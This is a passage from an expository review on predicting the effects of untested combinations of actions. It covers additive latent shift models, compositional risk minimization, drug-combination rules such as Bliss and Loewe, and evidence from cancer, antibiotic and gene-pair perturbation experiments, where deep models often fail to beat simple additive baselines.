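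### Two shifts and a nonlinear readout

Suppose two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, describe a cell's state, and a laboratory measures

x₁ = exp(z₁) × cos(z₂) and x₂ = exp(z₁) × sin(z₂).

Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, use this readout in a simulation. Both hidden numbers are 0 at baseline. Action A adds 1 to z₁, and action B adds 1 to z₂.

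| Regime | Hidden state | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A | (1, 0) | 2.72 | 0.00 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| A with B | (1, 1) | 1.47 | 2.29 |
| Prediction from adding effects on x₁ and x₂ | | 2.26 | 0.84 |

A alone has no effect on x₂, but it nearly triples x₂ when B is on. No rescaling of x₂ alone can make these effects add. They do add exactly if we treat x₁ and x₂ as the coordinates of a point and use the logarithm of its distance from the origin, z₁, and its angle, z₂. A multiplies the distance by 2.72, which adds a constant to z₁, and B turns the point by 57 degrees, which adds a constant to z₂.

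We could undo the readout here because we knew its formula. A real laboratory would have to learn the hidden variables from data, and the data might not determine them.

### The additive shift model

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that

x = f(z + Wa).

Here z is the hidden state a cell would have without any action, which varies from cell to cell. The list a gives the setting of each action, either on/off or a dose. Each column of W is the shift that one action causes, and f is an unknown readout. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without an action. The model therefore predicts the distribution of measurements across cells.

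The main theorem has three conditions:

- The readout f is smooth and adds no noise, and it has a smooth inverse, so the measurements determine the hidden state.
- The hidden states follow a normal distribution. We can then choose their units so that, in a reference regime, the hidden variables are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- We know the number of hidden variables, and the training regimes shift the hidden state in at least that many independent directions.

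Unlimited data then determine the hidden state behind every measurement and the shift in every training regime, up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden space. This ambiguity does not affect predictions, because the hidden states and the shifts rotate or reflect together.

The case of one hidden variable shows why this works. Let r(x) be the logarithm of the density of x under A divided by its density at baseline. If A shifts the hidden state by w, the formula for the normal distribution gives

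r(x) = wz − w²/2.

The readout cancels because it stretches both densities by the same factor at each x. Across baseline cells, the standard deviation of r equals the size of w, so we can find the size of the shift from the data and then solve for z. For example, if w is 1 and a measurement is three times as common under A as at baseline, the hidden state is ln 3 + 0.5, or about 1.6. We can't determine the sign of w because r stays the same when w and z both change sign, and this sign change is the reflection in the theorem.

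#### Which regimes become predictable

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a new regime is predictable if the difference between its list a and the reference regime's list is a weighted sum of the training regimes' differences from that same reference list. This is the linear-combination test for single effects, applied to hidden shifts. Data on the baseline and each single action are therefore enough to predict every combination. If the lists contain doses, the model also assumes that doubling a dose doubles its shift.

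We can write the prediction without mentioning hidden variables at all. Because each log ratio is linear in z, adding two shifts amounts to multiplying densities:

p(x; A with B) ∝ p(x; A) × p(x; B) / p(x; baseline).

This is the factor model's formula for two actions that share no factor. So with on/off actions, the additive shift model is a special case of the factor model if the theorem's first two conditions hold. The third condition, that the shifts vary, is needed to recover the hidden variables but not to predict combinations.

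The formula relies on the hidden states being normally distributed. If they follow another distribution, the log ratio is generally not linear in z, and multiplying densities can give the wrong answer even if the shifts add exactly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that their results extend to some other families of distributions but haven't proved it.

Learning hidden variables is still useful in practice. A laboratory may measure thousands of genes per cell, and it can't directly estimate densities in that many dimensions. A network with a few hidden variables makes the problem more manageable.

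#### A correct shift that the decoder can't use

Von Kügelgen and colleagues estimate the model with a "perturbation distribution autoencoder". An encoder network turns measurements from one regime into hidden states, the model adds the difference between that regime's shift and a second regime's, and a decoder network turns the results back into measurements. Training makes these simulated measurements match the distribution of real measurements from the second regime, for every pair of training regimes.

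In their simulation, A shifts the hidden state by (1, 0), B by (0, 1) and a third action C by (1, 1). Individual cells vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.25. The training data cover the baseline and each action alone.

For A with B, the hidden states are centred on (1, 1), as they are for C alone, and the prediction was accurate. For A with C, they are centred on (2, 1), which is four standard deviations from the nearest training regime. The model placed the hidden states correctly, but the decoder had been trained on very few such states, and its output didn't fully match the true distribution. Under C alone, only about three cells in 100,000 have a z₁ above 2. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for this problem.

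Strictly speaking, the readout in the simulation also breaks the first condition, because adding a full turn to z₂ gives the same measurements. This does no harm here, since the angles stay well within one turn. Noise mattered more. When there was little noise, the autoencoder predicted better than a linear version of the model, but its advantage disappeared as the noise increased. (Results on real gene data come in the next section.)

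### Compositional risk minimization

Mahajan and colleagues, whose image and text experiments came up earlier, assume that attributes add in the log density instead of shifting a hidden state. If an input x has attribute values v₁, …, v_m, its density is

p(x; v) = exp(−E₁(x, v₁) − … − E_m(x, v_m)) / Z(v).

Each "energy" E is an unknown function that measures how poorly x fits one attribute value. Z(v) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

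Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with two attributes that can each be +1 or −1. The inputs for each combination follow a normal distribution centred on (v₁, v₂), and (−1, −1) is missing from the training data. To recover it, we multiply the densities for (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) and divide by the density for (+1, +1). The result is a normal distribution centred on

(−1, +1) + (+1, −1) − (+1, +1) = (−1, −1),

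which is correct. Averaging the three training distributions could never give this answer, because few of their inputs lie near (−1, −1).

#### The region of reachable combinations

We write each combination as a list of 0s and 1s, with a position for every value of every attribute. A new combination is predictable if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for the training combinations, with weights that add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the discrete affine hull.

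In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured against different backgrounds, let the positions stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land. Suppose the training data lack waterbirds on land. Then

(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

In words, a landbird on land, minus a landbird on water, plus a waterbird on water gives a waterbird on land.

With two attributes, we can also find the region by drawing a dot for each value and a line for each combination in the training data. A new pair is predictable if a path of lines connects its two dots. For a service with ten promotions and ten messages, 19 well-chosen pairs can connect all 20 dots and so determine all 100 pairs. But even 50 pairs won't determine all 100 if they form two separate groups, like the unconnected actions in the earlier example.

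#### Training a classifier

Mahajan and colleagues want to predict the attributes from the input. An ordinary classifier trained on all the combinations in the data learns to give zero probability to any combination that never occurred. Their method avoids this in two steps:

1. Train a classifier that scores a combination by adding a score for each attribute value and an offset for the combination as a whole.
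2. Calculate the offsets for unseen combinations from an average over the training data.

The offset serves the same purpose as Z(v). In the earlier example with light, medium and heavy listeners, we had to divide the products by 2.273 to get probabilities, and an unseen combination needs a similar correction here.

The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing combination. The first three result columns are averages over experiments that each removed one combination from the training data.

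| Dataset | Ordinary training | Without step 2 | Full method | Full method, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 55.7% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 60.5% | 58.7% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5% | 30.4% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The second step accounts for much of the improvement. Removing a combination lowered the full method's score by only 1 or 2 points on MetaShift and CivilComments, but by 16 on MultiNLI. The additive assumption may fit MultiNLI less well, although the classifiers also had less training data when a combination was missing.

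### The condition behind both models

The additive shift model and compositional risk minimization both rely on density ratios, and Yi and colleagues show that they do so for a common reason. In their concept modulation models, a regime selects a setting, the setting determines a distribution of hidden states, and each hidden state produces measurements. In the additive shift model, for example, the setting is the total shift, and the hidden states follow a normal distribution centred on it.

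For a regime a and a reference regime a₀, they define the attribute potential of a hidden state c as the log-density ratio

Δ(c; a) = log p(c; a) − log p(c; a₀).

Suppose two models give the same distribution of measurements in every training regime. The argument about an unseen regime then goes as follows:

1. Under certain technical conditions, we can match the hidden states of the two models. Each state c in the second model corresponds to a state τ(c) in the first that produces the same measurements.
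2. The matching may stretch or squeeze the densities, but it does so by the same factor in every regime. The factor cancels in the ratio, so Δ₂(c; a) = Δ₁(τ(c); a) for every training regime.
3. The two models agree on an unseen regime exactly when this equation also holds there.

The last step replaces a question about complicated measurements with one about log ratios. To guarantee that the equation holds, we still need an assumption that links the unseen regime to the training regimes.

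Yi and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on c, the log ratio must be a weighted sum of known features of the regime, whose weights can depend on c in any way. The target's features must also be a weighted sum of the training regimes' features, with weights that add up to 1 (an affine combination). We can then combine the training regimes' equations using this second set of weights to get the target's equation. The constants match too, because probabilities must add up to 1.

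In the additive shift model, the features are the action settings. In compositional risk minimization, they are the lists of 0s and 1s, and no variables are hidden.

#### Allowing some interactions

The features can also include interactions. The result of Yi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, allows a list of interactions in the log density of the hidden states. If the list includes every subset of each group of actions on it, data on the listed combinations determine the distribution of measurements under all combinations.

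The limit applies only to the hidden states, so a nonlinear readout can still turn pair interactions, or even purely additive effects, into interactions of every order in the average measurements.

As in the factor model, the theory requires common support, here for the hidden states.

#### When regimes can have any shift

Yi and colleagues show that recovering the hidden variables is not enough to make new combinations predictable. In their model, the map from regime labels to settings is unrestricted, so we can give an unseen regime any setting without changing the fit to the training regimes.

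In the first example, data on the baseline, A alone and B alone determine the two hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. If the shift for A with B is unconstrained, it could be (1, 1), which gives measurements of 1.47 and 2.29, or (0, 0), which gives the baseline values of 1 and 0. Both fit the training data perfectly, as every value of c did in the first listening example.

A network has this freedom if it learns a separate vector for each regime, or if it computes the vector flexibly from the list of actions. Even if its hidden variables are exactly right, its predictions for new combinations depend on its implicit bias.

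Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the shifts of the training regimes can be recovered even if they don't add. Only extrapolation to new regimes requires them to add. A laboratory that has tried A, B and A with B could therefore check whether the three shifts add, and if they don't, it needs another rule. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider it an open question how to model interactions without losing the ability to extrapolate. The result on lists of interactions is a partial answer, but it requires data on every interaction the model allows.

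### Wholly new actions

Predicting the effect of a new combination of familiar actions is a different problem from predicting the effect of an action nobody has tried. In the three-action simulation, data from the baseline, A and B are enough to recover both hidden variables. But those data contain no information about C's shift, because C is only a label. To predict C's effect, we need a description that relates it to the other actions, such as a drug's chemical structure or a text about a treatment.

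Von Kügelgen and colleagues extend their model by describing each action with a list of numbers and assuming that the shift is a linear function of the description. They give this example:

| Action | Description |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| C | (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2) |

C's description equals A's plus 0.2 times B's, so its shift must be (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.2). The earlier readout then gives predicted measurements of 2.66 and 0.54. But if C's true shift is (1, 1), as in the simulation, the correct values are 1.47 and 2.29. The description makes C's effect identifiable, but if it leaves out what makes C different, the prediction is wrong and data on A and B can't reveal the mistake.

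If each description has 1,000 numbers and the laboratory has tried 100 actions, a new description will almost never be an exact weighted sum of the old ones. Shorter descriptions make an exact match more likely, but they are also more likely to omit something important. Analysts usually have to accept an approximate match.

#### Predicting experiments from their descriptions

*ExAtlas* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate matches to predict the results of social science experiments. Its method converts text about each experiment's treatment and outcome into a list of numbers. It looks for a weighted average of the lists from up to 30 similar experiments that comes close to the new experiment's list. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the distance between the average and the new list is more than 0.482 times the median distance to the similar experiments,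 the method makes no prediction. Otherwise, it predicts the average of their effects, using the same weights.

Bao and colleagues also derive a bound on the error. Let m be an ideal description containing the features that matter for an experiment's effect. Let αⱼ be the weight on earlier experiment j, and let m̄ be the weighted average of the earlier descriptions. Then

error ≤ L × |m − m̄| + (H/2) × Σ αⱼ|mⱼ − m̄|² + 2δ.

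The first term covers the distance between the new experiment and the weighted average, where L is the fastest rate at which the effect can change. The second covers the error from curvature between the earlier experiments, since a weighted average would predict a linear function exactly. H limits how sharply the effect can bend. The last term covers anything the description misses, which can change each effect by at most δ.

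For example, suppose a single number describes each experiment. Two earlier experiments, at 0 and 2, get equal weights, and the new one is at 1.1. If L is 0.5, H is 0.2 and δ is 0.03, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.21. If the predicted effect were 0.30, the true effect would be between 0.09 and 0.51.

But nobody can calculate such a range for a real experiment. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the archive doesn't reveal L or H, and that the text-based numbers are only a stand-in for the ideal description. The bound explains why the method should reject distant experiments, but not how far to trust a particular prediction.

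The method made predictions for 59 of 288 experiments in management and psychology and got the direction of the effect right every time. A simple average of the nine nearest experiments got the direction right for 86% of the same 59. In education, the method made predictions for 531 of 1,580 findings and got 96% of the directions right, but so did the simple average. Most of the education effects were positive, so direction was an easy test. The method's squared error on the education findings was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the simple average and 0.45 for the best alternative.

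#### Placing a treatment is not combining treatments

The method's weights can't be negative, so it never predicts an effect outside the range of the earlier ones. If the description of A with B lay halfway between those of A and B, the method would average their effects, as did the rule that gave 25 minutes in the first listening example. It can place a new treatment among similar ones, but it has no rule for adding their effects.

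Interactions can also mislead the method. In one published experiment, participants compared job candidates aged 25 and 50. The older candidate got stronger recommendations in a creative department with a competitive culture and in a strategy department with a cooperative one. The younger candidate did better when the cultures were swapped. Because the four conditions shared a treatment and outcome and differed only in context, their text-based descriptions were close together. An early version of the method used three of the conditions to predict the fourth and got the direction wrong. An ideal description would have put the conditions far apart, but the method can only check distances between the descriptions it has.

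### Where trained networks depart from the theorems

Real measurements contain noise, which the theorem for the additive shift model excludes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest treating the noise as extra hidden variables, but note that this makes it harder for the shifts to be varied enough. It actually makes the third condition impossible to satisfy, because the actions don't shift the noise. Yi and colleagues show that, for a class of models that includes this one, the data still determine the part of the hidden state that the actions shift, up to a linear transformation and a constant. The autoencoder also doesn't force its hidden states to follow a normal distribution. In the simulation, it recovered them up to rotation, stretching and skewing. This is harmless because shifts still add after such a transformation.

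*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls exact recovery generally unrealistic for modern networks and proves results that hold within a tolerance. It also separates whether different training runs produce consistent representations from whether those representations match the true hidden variables. Consistency across runs is weak evidence of a match, because networks with the same implicit bias can all be wrong in the same way.

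Small errors in the hidden variables can also grow. With the exponential readout, an error of 0.1 in z₁ changes the measurements by about 10%. If ten actions each have an error of this size in the same direction, the prediction for all ten together is off by a factor of about 2.7.

In simulations, researchers can compare learned variables with the true ones, but the usual scores for this comparison can be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every score it examined fails in at least one common setting. One popular score, based on correlations between learned and true variables, can wrongly reach 0.97 out of 1 when the true variables are correlated with each other.

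Another option is to test the predictions directly. Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, add a module to an image-generating network. The module learns a separate set of weights for changing each concept, such as an object's size or colour, and combines these weights to change several concepts at once. Their theorem shows that data on changes to one concept at a time can identify the concepts, assuming among other things that each concept is a linear function of the network's internal representation plus normal noise. They describe the network they train as an approximation to the model in the theorem, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. They therefore withhold certain combinations of concepts during training and compare the generated images with real examples of those combinations.

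## Evidence from drug and gene combination experiments

Laboratories have measured the effects of thousands of drug combinations and more than a hundred pairs of genes, along with the effects of each drug or gene on its own. We can train a model on the single actions, or on the single actions and some of the pairs, and compare its predictions with the measured effects of the other combinations. The actions in these experiments start together, so the experiments test rules for combining actions but not rules for order or timing.

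### Two rules for combining drugs

Pharmacologists have two standard rules for predicting a combination from single-drug data. Bliss independence combines the drugs' effects, and Loewe additivity combines their doses.

Suppose drug A lets bacteria grow to 80% of their normal level and drug B lets them grow to 70%. Under the Bliss rule, B removes the same share of growth whether or not A is present, so the two together should leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. *Additivity of inhibitory effects in multidrug combinations* (Russ and Kishony, 2018) multiplies the effects like this when the outcome is total growth, but adds the losses when the outcome is growth rate, so losses of 20% and 30% leave 50%. The formula for the Bliss rule therefore depends on the scale used to measure growth.

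Under Loewe, we express each dose as a fraction of the dose that would achieve a given effect alone. Two doses d_A and d_B together achieve that effect when

d_A/D_A + d_B/D_B = 1,

where D_A and D_B are the doses at which each drug alone achieves it. Half of A's dose for 50% inhibition plus half of B's should therefore give 50% inhibition. The rule needs a whole dose-response curve for each drug, so we can't apply it to actions that are only labels.

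Loewe suits drugs that act in the same way. The extreme case is to combine a drug with itself. Dose-response curves often have the form

growth = 1/(1 + (d/d₅₀)^h),

where d₅₀ is the dose that halves growth and h, the Hill coefficient, measures how steep the curve is. If h is 2, half of d₅₀ leaves 80% of normal growth. Bliss predicts that two such half doses leave 64%. But together they are just one full dose, which leaves 50%, as Loewe predicts.

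#### Adding more drugs separates the rules

The rules often give similar predictions for two drugs, but their predictions differ more as the number of drugs grows. The table shows the total dose needed to halve growth, with each drug's dose measured in units of its own d₅₀. The Bliss columns use the additive version, with equally strong drugs. The last column uses a curve that Russ and Kishony fitted to their measurements.

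| Drugs | Loewe | Bliss, h = 2 | Bliss, h = 3 | Fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.29 | 3.75 | 2.95 |

Russ and Kishony measured 172 combinations of up to ten drugs in three species of bacteria and in yeast. For the 45 pairs they tested on *E. coli*, neither rule was significantly better, because the difference between their predictions was small compared with the synergy (a stronger effect than the rule predicts) and antagonism (a weaker effect) between particular drugs. With more drugs, Bliss stayed accurate on average, while Loewe increasingly overestimated the inhibition.

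That is good evidence for using Bliss as a default when many different drugs are combined, but weaker evidence about any particular combination, because a rule can be right on average while overestimating some effects and underestimating others.

### Learning interactions from single-drug data

The Bliss and Loewe models each assume a fixed rule for how drugs combine. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) proposes DExtrI, a method that learns the rule from single-drug data. In the first listening example, the averages for the baseline, A and B did not determine the joint outcome. DExtrI can infer more because it uses the whole distribution of outcomes and makes a strong assumption about where the variation comes from.

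#### Why the spread is informative

Suppose a quarter of users listen for less than 5 minutes a day without any promotion, half for less than 10, and a quarter for more than 20. Promotion A raises the median from 10 to 20 minutes. If A doubles everyone's listening, the three figures become 10, 20 and 40. If A adds 10 minutes for everyone, they become 15, 20 and 30. Both cases have the same median but a different spread.

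To predict the effect of A and B together, we also have to assume that B acts like the natural variation between users. If B raises someone's listening time from 10 minutes to 20, that person must respond to A in the same way as someone who would have listened for 20 minutes without B. We can then use the heavier listeners in the group that received only A to estimate what A adds to B, even though nobody received both.

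In the simplest version of the model, the outcome is

Y = g(β_A x_A + β_B x_B + h(ε)).

The x's are doses, ε is random noise, and g and h are unknown curves. The noise is inside g with the drugs, so it moves the outcome along the same curve as they do. For example, if g is the exponential function, the drugs and the noise all multiply the outcome. If the noise came after g, the spread of outcomes would be the same at every dose, and we could learn nothing about the curve from it.

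The full model adds a separate curve for each drug and allows several interaction terms:

Y = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + g₁(β₁·x + h₁(ε)) + … + g_K(β_K·x + h_K(ε)).

Here β_k·x is a weighted sum of the doses, and the same ε enters every term.

The assumption about the noise may well be wrong in a drug screen, because some of the variation comes from measurement error, and an error in reading a plate is unrelated to how two drugs combine. The spread also doesn't solve the earlier problem in general, since we could add c·x_A x_B to the outcome for any c without changing the distribution of any single-drug result. The model excludes such a term because it requires every interaction to come from a curve that the noise also passes through.

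#### What the theorem requires

Šola and colleagues prove that unlimited single-drug data determine the outcome distribution for every combination of doses within the tested ranges. The main conditions are:

- The data cover a range of doses for each drug, including zero, so on/off data are not enough.
- The interaction part of the outcome always rises with ε. Each percentile of the outcomes then corresponds to one value of the noise.
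- The noise terms h_k(ε) have no upper or lower limit, so even single-drug data cover every part of the curves g_k.
- Each g_k is a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and is not itself a polynomial.
- Each interaction involves at least two drugs, and no two interactions involve the same set.
- The noise enters different interactions in clearly different ways, for example as ε in one and ε³ in another.

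The last condition is the least familiar, and an example with four drugs shows why some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose the noise enters every interaction as plain ε. In one model, drug 1 interacts with drug 2, and drug 3 with drug 4:

Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε) + exp(x₃ + x₄ + ε).

In the other, drug 2 interacts with drug 3, and drug 4 with drug 1:

Y = exp(x₂ + x₃ + ε) + exp(x₄ + x₁ + ε).

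If only one drug is present, at dose t, both models give exp(t + ε) + exp(ε), so they agree on the entire distribution of outcomes in every single-drug experiment. But with drugs 1 and 2 both at dose 1 and ε at its median of 0, the first model gives 8.39 and the second gives 5.44. So we can't determine which drugs interact with which from single-drug data.

The neural networks in DExtrI don't enforce all of the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the trained model. The team also used only one interaction term, because adding more rarely helped much.

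#### Results on two cancer drug screens

Šola and colleagues tested DExtrI on two screens that measured how well cancer cells survived. On the O'Neil screen, which covers 38 drugs and 39 cell lines, the models trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. On ALMANAC, which covers 101 drugs, they trained on about 1.36 million single-drug measurements and predicted about 2.05 million measurements of combinations.

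| Method | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Additive network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression (noise inside the network, no separate additive part) | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Generic network | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Linear regression | 1.76 | 0.87 |

The figures are mean squared errors after dividing the outcomes by the standard deviation of the training outcomes, which come from single drugs. Always predicting the average training outcome would therefore give an error of 1 on the training data. A constant guess could have a higher or lower error on the combinations, because their average and spread may differ, and the comparison doesn't include such a baseline.

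On O'Neil, DExtrI's error was 38% lower than the additive network's and 59% lower than the generic network's. On ALMANAC, the additive network did best, and the difference between DExtrI and the generic network was within the variation between training runs. DExtrI's extra term therefore helped a lot on O'Neil and hurt somewhat on ALMANAC. Even on O'Neil, its error was above 1, which is hardly accurate, although some of that error may reflect differences between cell lines, which the method takes as an optional input.

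The comparison also leaves out Bliss and Loewe, the obvious rules to try first. The additive network adds changes in survival, so if two drugs each leave 30% of cells alive, it predicts −40% survival for the pair. Bliss multiplies the survival fractions and predicts 9%. DExtrI can transform the sum so that strong effects level off, and some of its advantage on O'Neil may come from that alone. If so, Bliss would have achieved much of the same advantage without modeling interactions.

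Simulations with 40 variables suggest that most of the improvement over generic networks comes from the additive part. DExtrI's errors were 1% to 23% lower than the additive network's, while the generic network's errors were about three to 1,800 times as large as DExtrI's. But the generic network had at least 20 plain layers, which makes it hard to train, so a better-designed one might have had much smaller errors.

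### From pairs to larger antibiotic combinations

If single-drug data aren't enough, the natural next step is to measure pairs. In *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019) tested how well pairwise data predict the effects of larger combinations. They measured the effects of ten antibiotics on *E. coli*, singly and in all 45 pairs, then predicted the effects of combinations of three to ten.

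Their "dose model" starts from Bliss but lets each drug change the effective dose of every other. The change grows with the effective dose of the drug causing it and levels off when that dose is high. Each pair has two parameters, one for each drug's effect on the other. For larger combinations, the model multiplies the changes together.

Suppose drug A is at its d₅₀ with a Hill coefficient of 2, so it leaves 50% of normal growth on its own. If B halves A's effective dose, A leaves 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 80%. If C also halves it, A's effective dose is a quarter of the original and A leaves 94%. We calculate the fractions for B and C in the same way and multiply all three. This resembles the earlier product model for sequences, except that the multipliers apply to doses instead of behaviour.

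Katzir and colleagues measured 115 of the larger combinations. The table shows the typical error as a fraction of normal growth.

| | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Dose model | 0.077 |
| Bliss | 0.113 |
| Loewe | 0.173 |
| Difference between repeated experiments | 0.078 |

The dose model's error was no larger than the experimental noise. It explained 88% to 96% of the variation, depending on the number of drugs, while the Bliss model explained 50% to 85%. It also explained over 90% of the variation for nine combinations of three to five tuberculosis drugs.

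This is impressive for a model with 90 interaction parameters, since ten drugs have 968 combinations of three or more, even ignoring doses. However, the test became easier in one respect as combinations grew, because the team divided each drug's dose by the number of drugs in the mixture. Each drug in a ten-drug mixture was therefore at a tenth of its single-drug dose. Weak doses limit how large high-order interactions can be, as in the earlier calculation with mild and strong actions. The results don't show what happens when ten drugs are all at their full single-drug doses.

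*Use of multiple pharmacodynamic measures to deconstruct the Nix-TB regimen* reports that data on single drugs and drug pairs accurately predicted how a three-drug tuberculosis treatment changed three markers of disease over time in mice, but it tested only one three-drug regimen.

#### Evidence for higher-order interactions

Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, ran a much larger experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested all combinations of two to five drugs from a set of eight antibiotics, each at three low doses, or about 21,000 drug-dose combinations in all. They found that interactions not explained by smaller subsets of the drugs became more common as the number of drugs grew.

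The two studies disagree partly because they define "no further interaction" differently. For three drugs, Tekin and colleagues compare the observed growth with

w_A w_BC + w_B w_AC + w_C w_AB − 2w_A w_B w_C,

where each w is growth relative to normal. *Minimal biophysical model of combined antibiotic action* gives the same formula as a way to predict the triple from singles and pairs. But it is only one of several reasonable formulas.

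Suppose each of three drugs alone leaves 50% of normal growth and each pair leaves 40%. Here are the predictions for all three together:

| Rule | Predicted growth |
|---|---|
| Bliss, using single drugs only | 12.5% |
| Tekin and colleagues' formula | 35% |
| Dose model, with h = 2 and each drug at its d₅₀ | about 38% |
| No three-way term in the logarithm of growth | 51% |
| No three-way term in growth itself | 70% |

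If the true figure were 38%, the dose model would have no error. Under the formula of Tekin and colleagues, there would be a small antagonism that appears only with all three drugs, and under the last two rules there would be a synergy. Those two rules also predict more growth with three drugs than with two in this example, which is possible but usually unlikely. So the dose model can be accurate even when interactions by another definition are common.

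Noise may also explain part of the increase that Tekin and colleagues found. Their measure for a combination of N drugs uses the growth under every subset of those drugs. When growth is close to normal under all of them, as it tends to be at low doses, the standard error of the measure is about √(2^N − 1) times that of a single measurement, or 1.7 times for pairs and 5.6 times for five drugs. Unless the threshold for calling an interaction rises in proportion, noise alone will push more of the larger combinations past it. The team repeated each experiment at least three times, which reduces the noise but not the factor by which it grows as drugs are added.

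I think the pair-based predictions of Katzir and colleagues are the better guide for predicting growth, because they were compared directly with measured growth and with the noise in those measurements.

### Pairs of genes

Gene experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell instead of a single growth figure. The most widely used data on pairs come from Norman and colleagues, who worked with a line of human leukaemia cells and used CRISPR activation, a technique that increases the activity of chosen genes. They activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes, which is only 2.5% of the 4,950 possible pairs. The data cover the activity of 19,264 genes under each condition.

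Several groups have built deep networks to predict the effects of untested combinations. GEARS, for example, uses a database of known gene functions to relate genes to one another. Other groups train foundation models on measurements from millions of cells, then adapt them to a specific task.

#### The test against simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with two simple rules. The first predicts no change from untreated cells. The second adds the two single-gene effects to the untreated level, as in the first listening example, but in log activity. This second rule is the simplest case of the hidden additive shifts from the previous section, with measured log activities in place of hidden variables.

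The team trained the deep models on all 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. The main measure of error was the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, which used no pair data. The result was the same overall with a correlation measure and with other selections of genes.

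Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair. They asked the models' developers to check the code, and they gave two foundation models the true post-treatment activity of the targeted genes, which could only help those models. But they mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

#### Interactions in the same data

The additive rule did well because most effects in these data are close to additive. The team looked for interactions among 124,000 outcomes (1,000 genes under each of 124 pairs) and found 5,035, or about 4%. This count treats the narrow central peak of the deviations as noise, so there may also be many smaller interactions.

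In 2.3% of all outcomes, the two genes had effects in the same direction, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which the team calls buffering. In 0.6%, the combined effect was larger than the sum. Most of the remaining interactions involved genes with opposite effects.

Predicting these interactions is a separate test, and the additive rule can't be included because it never predicts one. The deep models did no better than the rule of no change, which assumes that the pair has no effect and so predicts an interaction wherever the two single effects have a large sum. This crude guess finds some of the buffering. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were seldom right.

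The predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary across perturbations for most genes. Several models predicted almost no change in two haemoglobin genes under a pair of perturbations, even though each perturbation alone strongly affected them. In that case, the models failed to use single-gene results in their training data.

By the earlier linear-combination test, the 62 training pairs don't determine the interaction in a new pair. A model can predict that interaction only if interactions follow a pattern across genes and the training pairs are enough to learn it.

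#### Genes that nobody has perturbed

The dispute also covers predictions for single genes absent from the training data, where adding known effects is impossible. For this task, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a low-rank model that describes each measured gene and each perturbed gene with ten numbers. They also tested a method that always predicts the average over the training perturbations.

None of the deep models consistently beat either of these on three datasets. When the team gave the linear model gene descriptions learned by two foundation models, its predictions beat the average but did not consistently beat those of the linear model trained on the perturbation data alone. A linear model beat all the other methods when its descriptions of the perturbed genes came from perturbation experiments in a different dataset. Perturbation data therefore helped more than a much larger amount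 of data on untreated cells.

### The dispute over baselines and metrics

Earlier papers had reported success for the same deep models, partly because they used weaker baselines. For unseen single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) compared GEARS with another deep network, a baseline that predicts no change, and a model that spreads effects through a network of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that the other deep network was never designed for unseen genes. They also note that the linear model in scGPT's comparison seems to have predicted no change for any gene it hadn't seen.

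Other groups have since found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple baseline outperforms the leading deep models. *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, found that simple averages performed comparably to three established methods. One of its baselines predicts the effect of a gene pair by averaging the results for the two genes, the same rule that gave 25 minutes in the first listening example. If such a rule performs about as well as a deep network, either the network has learned little about combinations or the score doesn't reflect what it has learned about them.

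#### Can the scores detect a good prediction?

Defenders of the deep models have focused on the second possibility. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some metrics in several newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open. It recommends choosing a metric that suits the intended use.

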